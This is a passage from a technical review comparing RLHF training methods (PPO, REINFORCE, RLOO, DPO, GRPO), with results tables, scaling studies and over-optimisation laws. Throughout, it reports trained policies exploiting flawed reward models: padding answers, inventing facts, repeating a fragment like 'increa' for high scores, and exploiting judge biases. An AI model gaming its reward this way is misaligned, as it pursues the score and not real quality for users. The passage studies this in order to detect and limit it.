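where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$. This is almost 1 when the probability is spread evenly over the vocabulary. If the likeliest token has a probability of 0.6 on average, it must lie between 0.40 and 0.64. Concentration therefore removes between about a third and 60% of this source of noise, and differences in reward add noise of their own. The training runs are better evidence.

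The first test varied $\lambda$, a PPO setting. Raising $\lambda$ adds noise but reduces reliance on the value model, so if noise were holding training back, a lower $\lambda$ should help. The team trained Llama-7B on HH-RLHF with a learned reward model and set $\lambda$ to 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1.0. Reward rose with each increase.

So errors in the value model did more harm than the noise it removed would have. The noise could still have been severe, because a poor value model would produce the same ordering either way. Setting $\lambda$ just below 1 also relies on the value model more than it seems to. At 0.95, the prediction error at the last token, where the reward model's score arrives, has a weight of only 0.05 for a token 59 places earlier.

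The second test concerned the clip, which acts only when a token's probability has moved outside a set range since sampling. The share of the loss it affects therefore shows how far the policy moves while training on one batch. This share averaged below 5% per batch for every pairing of model and dataset. Removing the clip from both the policy and the value model did no harm and may have helped slightly.

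However, the training schedule left little need for clipping. Every method took two gradient steps per batch at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, and on the first step the ratio is 1, so nothing is clipped. An average clipping rate of 5% could therefore mean 10% on the second step. In the runs with Pythia-6.9B, an open research model, each step used 256 answers, so two steps were enough to use each of the batch's 512 answers once. These runs show that clipping is unnecessary when the policy changes little within a batch, but they did not test heavier reuse of samples.

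Ahmadian and colleagues also questioned whether each token needs its own advantage. The reward model scores only the finished answer, and each step only adds the chosen token to the text. They therefore treated the whole answer as one action. REINFORCE can then use a running average of past rewards as its baseline, with no value model.

They compared these methods on HH-RLHF and on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with summaries. GPT-4 judged the models' answers to 1,000 test prompts against reference answers from the datasets. In the table, "plain policy gradient" means PPO with $\lambda=1$ and without clipping or the probability ratio. It still uses a value model as its baseline. RAFT samples several answers to each prompt and fine-tunes the policy on the best one.

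| Method | Summaries, Pythia-6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia-6.9B | Dialogue, Llama-7B | Average tokens per reply, Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four samples | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% | 60.6 |
| RAFT, four samples | 73.2% | 42.1% | 63.3% | 62.4 |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% | 47.2 |
| Plain policy gradient | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% | 39.1 |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% | 16.5 |
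| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% | 104.4 |

The paper reports that the plain policy gradient beats PPO by 3.2 to 20.3 percentage points, although the win rates above give a minimum of 2.8. The largest gap comes from a PPO run whose replies averaged only 16.5 tokens, which suggests the run went badly. Since removing the clip changed little, most of PPO's deficit probably comes from a $\lambda$ below 1. An engineer can correct that within PPO by setting $\lambda$ to 1.

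REINFORCE with a baseline matched or beat the plain policy gradient in all three columns, so a separate advantage for each token brought no benefit here. RLOO did better still, but generating four answers to each prompt adds sampling time.

### A team that needed more restraint

A year earlier, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) had reported that PPO needed extra constraints to train steadily. Most of the experiments used a 7-billion-parameter Chinese version of LLaMA and a reward model trained on comparisons by hired annotators. With ordinary PPO, the training loss settled and the reward climbed, but the answers did not improve in evaluations by people or GPT-4. The answers became longer and more predictable, and the KL divergence rose.

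Zheng and colleagues call this "pattern collapse" and attribute it to the policy exploiting the reward model, which makes it a case of over-optimisation. Their reward model had a weakness that a policy could exploit. In the Chinese test pairs where it disagreed most with the annotators, it favoured longer answers, some of which contained invented facts.

Their remedy, PPO-max, rescales each reward using the mean and variance of past rewards, clips it, and adds a KL penalty at every token. It also trains the value model before the policy, and mixes some pretraining text into the updates to protect the model's general knowledge. Training then stayed steady for 10,000 steps. On prompts that invited harmful answers, people preferred the English PPO-max model in 62% of comparisons and its SFT version in 5%. On requests for help, the figures were 44% and 30%. The team did not compare PPO-max with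 REINFORCE, so its success does not show that PPO was necessary.

The two teams agree that PPO's clipping matters little. Zheng and colleagues found that changing the clipping range had little effect and that clipping did not stabilise training as a KL penalty did. Ahmadian's team used a KL penalty in every method. When Zheng's team ran PPO on a model without SFT, the model's ability to write deteriorated severely. This fits Ahmadian's premise that simple methods work because the starting policy is good.

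A third set of PPO settings helps narrow down why one team needed more constraints. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tuned Llama-2-7B on HH-RLHF, and CodeLlama models of 7 to 34 billion parameters on programming problems.

| Setting | Ahmadian and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy learning rate | $10^{-6}$ | $5\times10^{-7}$ | $10^{-5}$ |
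| Answers sampled, then used per update | 512 and 256 (Pythia) | 128 and 32 | 512 and 128 |
| $\lambda$ | Best at 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| KL penalty weight | 0.03 or 0.10 | 0.05 in the main test | 0.1 |

A high learning rate can't explain why Zheng's team had more trouble, because theirs was the lowest of the three. Each of their updates used far fewer answers, which makes gradients noisier, and they made four updates in each pass over a batch. But they tested an extreme form of sample reuse by comparing the policy with the original reference model throughout, as though the store of old samples were unlimited, and this caused only some fluctuation late in training.

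The most likely explanation is that the teams were looking for different failures. Zheng's team noticed that answers had stopped improving even as reward rose. Ahmadian and colleagues state that they did not study over-optimisation, and they judged each method at the checkpoint with the highest test reward. Most of PPO-max's constraints limit how far the policy can over-optimise a flawed reward score, and a policy trained with REINFORCE can also over-optimise that score.

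The KL penalty doesn't always matter as much as it did for Zheng's team. When Xu and colleagues removed it from PPO on HH-RLHF, the score from a reward model not used in training fell only from 0.718 to 0.705. Doubling the penalty's weight to 0.2 instead lowered the score to 0.629. That reward model may share some errors with the one used in training, so it could miss answers that people would dislike.

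Xu and colleagues also provide the best evidence of where the argument against PPO's safeguards stops applying. They started with PPO using batches of 64 answers, then added three stabilising measures in turn: rescaling the advantages, increasing the batch size, and slowly updating the reference model toward the policy. On dialogue, the three measures together raised the score from 0.706 to 0.718. The score after SFT was 0.532, so PPO without these measures already gave almost all of the improvement.

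On APPS, a set of programming problems, the reward was 10 for a program that passed every test and 0 otherwise. With five attempts per problem, CodeLlama-34B solved 38.6% of the introductory problems before PPO. The crude version of PPO cut this to 18.0%. Rescaling the advantages brought it back to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and the moving reference model raised it to 44.4%.

Noise was therefore tolerable when a learned reward model gave every reply a graded score, but damaging when the model being trained wrote no working program for many problems. REINFORCE is a reasonable choice for tuning models of around 7 billion parameters for dialogue and summarisation, but these results don't support removing every stabilising measure when a checker gives sparse rewards.

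### What changes when DPO replaces reinforcement learning

RLOO with two samples is closer to DPO than the names suggest. Both change the weights along the same direction,

$$g = \nabla\log\pi(y_w|x) - \nabla\log\pi(y_l|x)$$

which raises the probability of the better answer and lowers that of the worse one. They differ in the size of the step:

$$\text{RLOO: } \tfrac{1}{2}(R_w-R_l)\,g \qquad\qquad \text{DPO: } \beta\,\sigma(-m)\,g$$

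Here $m$ is the bracketed term in the DPO loss, which measures how far training has separated the two answers. With $\beta=0.1$, the factor on $g$ is 0.050 at the start of training and 0.038 once $m$ reaches 0.5, regardless of how much better the preferred answer was. RLOO, by contrast, takes a larger step when the reward gap is larger.

The other difference is that RLOO uses fresh answers while standard DPO uses fixed pairs. Comparing them therefore changes both the step size and the data, so the result can't show which one mattered.

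RAFT partly separates the two, since it trains on fresh answers with ordinary supervised learning. With four samples per prompt, it finished 0.8 to 4.7 points behind RLOO in the three tests by Ahmadian and colleagues, so most of the benefit did not require a policy gradient. But RAFT learns only from the top-ranked answer, so a ranking mistake harms it more. When the team added strong random noise to the reward model's scores, RAFT's reward fell much further than RLOO's, and with two samples it trailed by as much as 9.9 points.

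Xu and colleagues give a theoretical reason to distrust fixed pairs. They prove that any policy PPO can reach by optimising a fitted reward model also minimises the DPO loss, but that the DPO loss has other minimisers too. Suppose there are three possible answers, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the data contain one pair, in which the first answer beats the second. If the policy's probabilities for these two are $a$ and $b$, the loss is

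$$\log\big(1+(b/a)^\beta\big)$$

which reaches its minimum of zero whenever $b=0$. A policy with probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 is then as good as one that always gives the first answer, even though nobody has ever rated the third. PPO's KL penalty rules this policy out, because the reference model never produces the third answer.

The example is extreme, because real language models give every response some probability. But in a small simulation with eight prompts and eight possible responses, DPO raised the probability of one response that was not in the data from 0.11 to 0.23. As noted earlier, DPO can lower the probability of both responses in a pair, and the probability they lose has to go to other responses, which may not be in the data.

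### PPO against DPO

On HH-RLHF with Llama-2-7B, Xu and colleagues found that PPO did better than DPO. GPT-4 compared replies to 100 test prompts and preferred PPO's in 42 cases and DPO's in 30, with 28 ties. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven among the 72 decided cases would occur about one time in five. Human judges preferred PPO by 45% to 29%, but GPT-4 agreed with them on only 60% of comparisons. A reward model not used in training scored PPO at 0.718 and DPO at 0.611. This difference is clearer, but a learned score measures quality less directly.

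Ahmadian and colleagues had found the opposite on the same dataset. In their Llama-7B test, DPO beat the dataset's preferred replies 61.9% of the time and PPO 32.0%. In Xu's experiments, DPO won 55% of the time and PPO 57%. The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the two teams used different Llama versions and Xu's counted a tie whenever swapping the order of the replies changed GPT-4's verdict. Still, DPO's win rate differed by only about 7 points between the two studies, while PPO's differed by 25. How a team sets up PPO seems to matter more than whether it chooses PPO or DPO.

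Other evidence suggests a small advantage for well-tuned PPO. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) reviews comparisons by the Tülu team, including work by Ivison and colleagues, in which PPO slightly outperformed DPO on several benchmarks. The same work found that larger reward models improved performance. PPO can benefit from a better reward model without new human comparisons, whereas standard DPO has no separate reward model to improve.

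DPO also depends more than PPO on how well its data match the policy. When Xu and colleagues trained on only the basic helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, DPO scored 0.544, barely above SFT at 0.532, while PPO reached 0.602. DPO is a sensible first choice when the comparisons are good and cover a broad range, because it avoids the sampling and tuning that PPO requires. The case for generating new answers is much stronger when the comparisons are narrow or come from models unlike the one being trained.

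### Fresh answers or fixed pairs

Xu and colleagues tested this by running DPO in rounds. In each round, the policy generated new answers, a learned reward model labelled them, and DPO trained on the new pairs. The resulting policy became the reference model for the next round. On HH-RLHF, the score rose from 0.611 with fixed pairs to 0.678 with iterative DPO, closing 63% of the gap to PPO's 0.718. GPT-4 rated PPO's answer better in 36 of 100 cases and iterative DPO's in 28, a difference that could easily be chance.

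The effect was larger on SafeRLHF, a dataset in which people rate both helpfulness and safety. The team wanted a model that puts safety first and measured the results with separate learned models. After DPO on the fixed pairs, Llama-2-7B gave safe answers 55.4% of the time. Fine-tuning first on the dataset's safe answers, so that the policy started closer to the data, raised this to 71.8%. One round with fresh answers raised it to 86.7% and a second to 99.7%, about the same as PPO's 99.5%.

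Iterating DPO on new samples fixed the safety problem but made the answers less helpful. On a helpfulness scale where zero matches Beaver, an existing safety-tuned model, DPO on fixed pairs scored −1.62 after the extra fine-tuning. The first iterative round scored −3.22 and the fourth −2.96. PPO scored 1.69 without the extra fine-tuning and 4.47 with it.

Iterative DPO also replaces human labels with a reward model's, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of new samples. The reward model's labels can be more consistent than the original ones. Careful selection of old pairs can also achieve part of what new samples achieve. Deleting pairs in which both answers were unsafe raised the safety rate of DPO on fixed data from 71.8% to 80.8%, and helpfulness rose to 2.46. Also deleting pairs in which both answers were safe raised the safety rate to 95.8% but lowered helpfulness to −2.86.

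On programming tasks, iterative DPO lowered CodeLlama-34B's scores even though it used fresh answers and test results supplied exact labels. On the introductory APPS problems, the model scored 38.6% after SFT, 34.2% after iterative DPO and 44.4% after PPO. PPO did not help the 7-billion-parameter model, which scored 29.4%, compared with 30.0% after SFT. On the harder CodeContests test problems, the 34-billion-parameter model solved 15.2% after SFT, 22.4% after PPO and 3.2% after iterative DPO. After DPO on fixed pairs, it solved none, and much of its output was meaningless code.

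For many APPS problems the model could not produce a correct program, so the team used a solution from the dataset as the preferred answer. In those pairs only the rejected answer was newly generated by the model, which may explain part of the failure. The team also kept DPO's learning rate at $10^{-6}$ while searching over batch sizes. The results are good evidence against using DPO in this form for sparse programming rewards, but weaker evidence that every preference loss would fail there.

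### Seventeen algorithms on one small model

Spangher and colleagues, most of them at Google Research, ran the broadest comparison. They tuned a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, using more than 3,500 training runs and 30,000 hours on Google's TPU chips. For each algorithm, they tried three values for each of three settings. The reward came from a 2-billion-parameter reward model or, for some of the summaries, from a formula combining word overlap with a length penalty.

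A 7-billion-parameter Gemma model then compared each policy trained on the reward model with the SFT model on 200 prompts. The results for the main methods were:

| Method | Wins on summaries | Wins on dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69% | 69% |
| DPO, with fresh preferences | 69% | 69% |
| IPO, a relative of DPO | 69% | 51% |
| Fine-tuning on the best of several samples | 68% | 58% |
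| REINFORCE | 64% | 67% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |

PPO scored 11 and 10 points below REINFORCE with a baseline. These gaps are a little over twice the standard error for 200 prompts, so they are probably real. The order near the top is much less certain. IPO tied for second on summaries but barely beat SFT on dialogue, so a method's rank can depend heavily on the task.

The DPO run in this table collected new preferences during training. Its tie with REINFORCE is evidence that the choice of loss matters little once both methods use fresh answers. This result doesn't support DPO on fixed pairs, which is what most engineers mean by DPO.

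The judge was only about 70% accurate, which adds further doubt. If its mistakes were random, even a policy that always gave the better answer would win only about 70% of comparisons. GRPO's 75% win rate may be luck, or GRPO may have learned to exploit a bias that the judge shares with the reward model. Such a bias could also create differences between methods that people wouldn't notice, and random mistakes would make real differences look smaller.

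The hyperparameter search for PPO also left out settings that had mattered in other studies. The team varied only the learning rate, the KL weight and the sampling temperature, which controls how random the generated text is. They did not report varying $\lambda$, batch size or the scaling of advantages, and Xu's team had shown that the last two can determine whether PPO helps at all. Most algorithms did best at the lowest learning rate in the planned search, $10^{-7}$, so an even lower rate might work better.

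Some runs earned high rewards for useless text. One policy responded to a summary request by repeating the fragment "increa" dozens of times. Spangher and colleagues warn that such runs can inflate the reward scores, and that training against a reward model is harder when the reward model and the policy are both small.

RLOO and GRPO also outperformed PPO in the 2026 tests by He and colleagues. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compares 20 variants of DPO under identical conditions, with repeated runs, and finds none significantly better than DPO after correcting for the number of comparisons. The choice of DPO variant therefore seems less important than the choice between fixed and fresh data.

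The choice between DPO and reinforcement learning made more difference in that study. At 1.5 billion parameters, SGRPO, a variant of GRPO, beat DPO by 8.9 points. But the order of the algorithms changed between 3 and 7 billion parameters. A benchmark at a single size, such as the one on Gemma 2B, can't detect such a change, so an engineer tuning a larger model should treat its ranking as a list of methods to compare again at that model's size.

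## Do the gains from RLHF hold as models grow?

Most of the policies compared so far had between 2 and 9 billion parameters. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained policies of about 9, 32 and 200 billion parameters and found that the larger ones gained less from RLHF. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain over SFT fell from 4.4 percentage points for the 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9 for the 200-billion-parameter one.

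Those figures are averages over three reasoning tests: MATH (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming problems). All three have checkable answers, but the training reward came from a learned model. Hou and colleagues had trained that model partly on preferences between chat replies and partly on reasoning answers labelled right or wrong. The size comparison covered only reasoning, so it doesn't show whether people would also notice less improvement in a larger model's conversation.

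A stronger model has fewer mistakes to correct, which alone could shrink the gain from RLHF. The 9-billion-parameter model averaged 32.3% on the three tests after SFT, so its 4.4-point gain removed about 6.5% of its errors. The 200-billion-parameter model would have had to start at about 71% for its 1.9-point gain to remove the same share, and that seems too high for a 2024 chat model on tests this hard. Having fewer mistakes to correct therefore probably isn't the whole explanation. Using a reward model smaller than the policy isn't the whole explanation either, because the gains also shrank with a 200-billion-parameter reward model.

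### More samples and larger reward models

Hou and colleagues also tested whether sampling more answers per prompt would raise the gain. They ran PPO on the 9-billion-parameter policy with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 answers per prompt, enlarging the batch in proportion so that the number of updates stayed the same. Most of the improvement came from increasing the number of answers from one to four.

Even that step may be partly due to the set-up. The team rescaled each reward by the mean and spread of its group, as GRPO does. When a group has only one answer, its reward equals the group mean, so the formula gives no training signal. The single-answer run must therefore have handled rewards differently.

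The table gives average scores on the three tests above plus GSM8K (school arithmetic) and MMLU (general knowledge). The SFT model averaged 50.7.

| Answers per prompt | Reward model | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 billion | 52.3 | 52.0 |
| 4 | 32 billion | 53.5 | 53.6 |
| 16 | 9 billion | 53.0 | 53.1 |
| 16 | 32 billion | 53.6 | 53.9 |

With four answers per prompt, the larger reward model added 1.2 points to PPO's score. Sampling 16 answers instead of four with that reward model added only another 0.1. But the larger reward model helped mainly with reasoning. On AlignBench, a Chinese test of general chat quality, the smaller one did clearly better, and sampling 16 answers per prompt lowered the score. Hou and colleagues suspect that the larger reward model overfitted noise in the preference data.

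PPO and GRPO reached equal results, but Hou and colleagues remark that methods without a value model, such as GRPO, were less stable than PPO during training. They addressed this by multiplying every negative reward by a constant $\alpha$ below 1, to limit the side effects of lowering an answer's probability, which also affect DPO. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the four GRPO advantages from the earlier example change from 1.60, 0, −0.53 and −1.07 to 1.60, 0, −0.27 and −0.53.

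The fix changes what the policy learns by counting a shortfall half as much as an equal excess, which favours ways of answering whose scores vary widely. The team published neither the value of $\alpha$ nor a comparison run without it. Even with the fix, GRPO's reward rose less steadily than PPO's, and its policy moved further from the SFT model and wrote longer answers.

Ahmadian and colleagues had removed the value model from training at 7 billion parameters without trouble, so model size can't explain the disagreement. Sample reuse might explain it, because Ahmadian's runs took two gradient steps on each batch and Hou's took eight. The extra steps gave the policy more opportunity to drift from the version that generated the samples.

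### Does the optimiser or the reward model set the limit?

When Hou and colleagues trained on more than 200,000 prompts, the reward kept rising but most test scores levelled off early. This suggests that the problem was the reward model rather than the optimiser, which was still raising the reward.

Another of their results suggests that PPO also did not make full use of the reward model. In best-of-N selection, the SFT model writes N answers to a question and the reward model picks the one it scores highest, with no further training of the policy. On reasoning tests, this improved results much more than PPO training with the same reward model and N answers per prompt. The reward model could therefore identify better answers than the policy had learned to write through PPO.

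The comparison slightly favors best-of-N over PPO, because best-of-N gets N attempts at each test question and the trained policy gets only one. Best-of-N also stays close to the starting model, where the reward model is most reliable. Its KL divergence from that model is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, or only 1.8 nats for 16 answers.

Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) found a similar shortfall in larger policies, of about 25 and 150 billion parameters. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they report that PPO did only about as well as picking the best of five SFT answers. When they increased the training set from one million prompts to six million, the smaller policy's overall test score stayed at 37.7. In the longer training run, scores peaked at around step 3,500 and then declined.

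The new prompts hadn't helped because many answers earned higher rewards than they deserved. A generative reward model, a language model that compares two answers, scored each of the policy's answers against a reference. The reference was a known solution for reasoning tasks and, for other tasks, the best of several SFT answers as chosen by a Bradley–Terry reward model. On about 90% of the new prompts, the policy's answer scored above 0.5, meaning the generative reward model judged it better than the reference. The team read the high-scoring answers and found that many were worse than the reference and contained patterns that inflated the score. This problem was more common and more severe at higher scores.

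Shen and colleagues also compared sources of reward under the same optimiser, PPO. On tasks with a verifiable reward, such as running code against tests, performance improved throughout training. With a generative reward model that was given the correct solution, it improved until about step 2,800. With a Bradley–Terry model, or a generative one without the solution, it improved until about step 2,100 and then fell. This order suggests that PPO was not the only limit. But the tasks also differed (creative writing has no checker, for example), so the reward source may not explain the whole difference.

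To remedy this, they kept only the 10% of the five million new prompts on which the policy scored lowest, and they began training with programming and mathematics. Compared with PPO on the original million prompts, this raised the overall score by 1.1 points at both policy sizes, and by 1.2 and 1.4 points on a harder test set. People rated the large policy's answers at 67.6, up from 64.4. Keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts gave worse results.

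The team had selected the prompts using only the smaller policy, so in this case a result from a 25-billion-parameter model carried over to one six times its size. The selection may have worked for both because it depends heavily on the reward model's weaknesses, which stay the same when the policy changes.

These studies suggest that the optimiser affects how quickly and fully a policy learns from the reward model, while errors in the reward model determine when further training stops helping. A more stable optimiser would not have prevented the decline after step 3,500.

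### A law for over-optimisation

Predicting when that decline begins would be useful, but people cannot rate enough answers to follow quality closely through a run. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its score as the true quality of an answer. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. Finally, they used PPO with no KL penalty to tune a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 policy on the score from one of the smaller reward models, and tracked the true score during training.

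The true score rose and later fell, following the formula

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{init}})}$$

where $\pi_{\text{init}}$ is the policy before reinforcement learning and $R$ is the gain over it, in standard deviations of the true score. The constant $\alpha$ measures how much optimisation helps at first, and $\beta$ how quickly the reward model's errors cancel that benefit. (Neither is related to the constants with the same names above.) Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$, where the gain equals $\beta d$.

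For example, with $\alpha = 1.0$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the gain peaks at $d = e^{1.5} \approx 4.5$, a KL divergence of about 20 nats. It falls back to zero when $\log d = \alpha/\beta = 2.5$, a KL divergence of about 148 nats.

| KL divergence (nats) | $d$ | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 1.52 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.79 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0 |

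In this example, the policy reaches 85% of the best possible gain at 5 nats. Training further, from 5 to 50 nats, barely changes true quality, although the reward model's score keeps rising roughly in proportion to $d$. Stopping well before the peak therefore sacrifices little true quality. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the formula can't hold very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

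With larger reward models, $\alpha$ stayed about the same and only $\beta$ changed, which gave better true scores. If a better reward model lowered $\beta$ in the example from 0.4 to 0.3, the peak would move from 20 nats to about 106, and the best gain would rise from 1.8 to 3.1. So a modest improvement in the reward model can allow much longer training with no change to the optimiser.

More preference data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. Training for four epochs instead of one made no difference to the true score, but using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

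The team also compared the 1.2-billion-parameter policy with a 6-billion-parameter one. The larger policy started from a higher true score and gained less, a pattern Hou and colleagues later found too. Both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between the reward model's score and the true score was almost the same, so the larger policy was no more prone to over-optimisation. It may have gained less because it already gave many of the answers that the reward model favours. Two sizes, both small by current standards, are not enough to establish a trend.

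Best-of-N reached a given true score at a much lower KL divergence than PPO, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may be wrong for the other. But when the team plotted true score against the reward model's score, PPO peaked higher than best-of-N. PPO's poor results in Hou's comparison are therefore not inherent to the method.

Adding a KL penalty to PPO had the same effect as stopping training earlier. It did not raise the true score at a given KL divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend on the settings. The penalty that Zheng and colleagues found essential may have worked the same way, by keeping the policy from reaching the point where the true score declines.

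Replacing reinforcement learning with DPO doesn't avoid over-optimisation, because DPO follows a similar curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) uses win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of a true score for DPO and related methods. Gao's formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not stop the win rates from declining and may have made the decline worse.

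Gao's team could not find an equally clean rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the gain from any policy satisfies

$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of true quality, and $p$ the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because the best of $n$ independent, normally distributed values is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above average. The $M$ comparisons contain at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant, and the data provide no information about the rest.

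If $p$ is 1%, 100,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9 standard deviations, and a KL divergence beyond 7.6 nats does not increase that maximum. With a million comparisons, the maximum gain is 4.5 standard deviations and the KL threshold is 9.9 nats. Ten times as much data raises the maximum gain by about 14%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted pattern using a 70-billion-parameter reward model's scores as the true reward. They trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons, and the pattern explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gains. They optimised by best-of-N and by reweighting the starting model's answers, so the limits in nats do not apply directly to PPO, which uses more KL divergence for the same gain. The bound also treats the quality of each answer as independent of the others, but a real reward model can generalise between similar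 answers.

Under those assumptions, changing the optimiser cannot raise the limit set by the data. This could also help explain why the gains still shrank with Hou's 200-billion-parameter reward model, since a larger reward model adds no new comparisons.

### Two current pipelines

In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) applied RLHF to models of 8 and 14 billion parameters that write out their reasoning before answering. They used a simple form of GRPO with no KL penalty and only one gradient step per batch, so clipping had no effect. The reward model had 72 billion parameters and was trained on 82,000 preference pairs.

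Prompts unfamiliar to the reward model often made training unstable or caused it to collapse, because the model's scores on them were misleading. The team therefore used only prompts from the reward model's training data. They also removed mathematics and competitive programming prompts, for which a checker would be more reliable than the reward model. In an early run that still included mathematics, the score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, fell by 2%.

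On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests with answers judged by GPT-4 Turbo, RLHF raised the score of the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model by 18.2 points and that of the 14-billion-parameter model by 19.2. The gain on this test did not shrink with size, but the larger model is less than twice as big. Scores on recent LiveCodeBench problems also rose, by 10.6 and 9.2 points respectively, even though the RLHF prompts contained no programming. Wang and colleagues attribute this to shorter and less repetitive answers.

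RLHF seriously weakened one skill, following exact instructions. Scores on IFEval, which uses a program to check whether a model obeys instructions such as a word limit, fell by 20.8 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 12.4 for the 14-billion one. The reward model favoured qualities that can conflict with such instructions. Further training, including a stage with a rule-based checker, raised the scores above their pre-RLHF level.

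To test the effect of reward model size, the team trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. With the smallest reward model, the policy earned higher scores by writing longer answers. Answer length was much steadier with the largest, and the AIME 2025 score was about 3 points higher. The smallest and largest had scored 92.0 and 95.2 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, so a small difference in RewardBench scores can correspond to a large difference in training.

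With the 7-billion-parameter reward model, training collapsed early unless the team added stabilising measures. The table shows the best checkpoint before collapse. Every run had a small KL penalty. Style control adjusts the Arena-Hard score to separate substance from style.

| Settings with the 7-billion reward model | Best step | Arena-Hard | With style control |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, loss averaged over all tokens | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 |
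| Loss averaged within each answer first | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 |
| The same, with rewards squeezed between −1 and 1 | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 |

Limiting the rewards kept the run stable for another 400 steps and raised the Arena-Hard score by 2.1 points, but the style-controlled score fell by 0.8. Some of the extra training may have improved style more than substance, although a difference of 0.8 between single runs could be due to chance.

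With the 72-billion-parameter reward model, an 8-billion-parameter policy scored 90.0 on Arena-Hard with all three measures and 91.0 with none. The two tests used different policies, so the reward model may not be the only reason for the contrast. The results are still good evidence that apparent optimiser instability can come from a noisy reward, and that improving the reward model can remove the need for a more complex algorithm.

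*Rufus-Air*, by Amazon's Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), uses a larger policy and a smaller reward model. The policy is a mixture-of-experts model with 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active for each token, and the reward model is an open model with 8 billion parameters. Wang's team ran RLHF before the other reinforcement learning stages, partly because shorter answers made later training more efficient. Chang's team ran it last, to limit how long the policy could exploit a reward that is easy to game.

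With Claude Sonnet 4 as judge, the win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on Arena-Hard's hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. The monitored mathematics and instruction-following scores changed by at most 1.3 points. So a large policy can still gain substantially from a reward model less than a tenth of its total size, at least in chat quality as another language model judges it. This differs from Hou's finding on reasoning tests, perhaps mainly because the tests differ.

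Chang and colleagues published curves of the training reward, the reward on held-out Arena-Hard prompts, and answer length, and released the checkpoint from iteration 29. The held-out curve can show whether the improvement extends to new prompts, but not whether the model was over-optimised, because the reward model used in training also produces these scores. Win rates from the separate judge could show over-optimisation, but the team reports them only for the start of the stage and the released checkpoint, so these results can't show where true quality peaked.

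They optimised the raw score with a length penalty, because answers had grown longer in earlier stages without becoming more useful. The penalty lowers the score of an over-long answer only if that score is positive. But a Bradley–Terry score has no natural zero, so the score above which the penalty applies is arbitrary. The reward model gave even the preferred answers in HH-RLHF, the source of the training prompts, an average of −4.2. The policy's own answers may well score higher, but any that score below zero are not penalised for length.

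The choice of prompts also mattered. On prompts from HelpSteer3, a more varied preference dataset, the 8-billion-parameter reward model could not score answers reliably. The reward rose slowly while science and instruction-following results got worse. Wang's team had included HelpSteer3 in the training data for its 72-billion-parameter reward model, and RLHF on prompts from that data worked well. Prompts that work well with one reward model may therefore make results worse with another.

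### Detecting reward hacking during a run

Both pipelines relied on separate benchmarks to show whether a higher reward meant better answers. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, look for warning signs inside the reward model instead. Their model, InfoRM, compresses each answer into a vector before scoring it, and training maximises

$$I(S;Y) - \beta\, I(X;S\mid Y)$$

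where $X$ is the text, $S$ the vector and $Y$ the human choice. Mutual information, $I$, measures how much knowing one quantity reveals about another. The objective therefore keeps what predicts the choice and discards other details. It can't remove a bias that the labels contain, however. If people usually chose the longer answer, length would help predict their choices and the vector would retain it.

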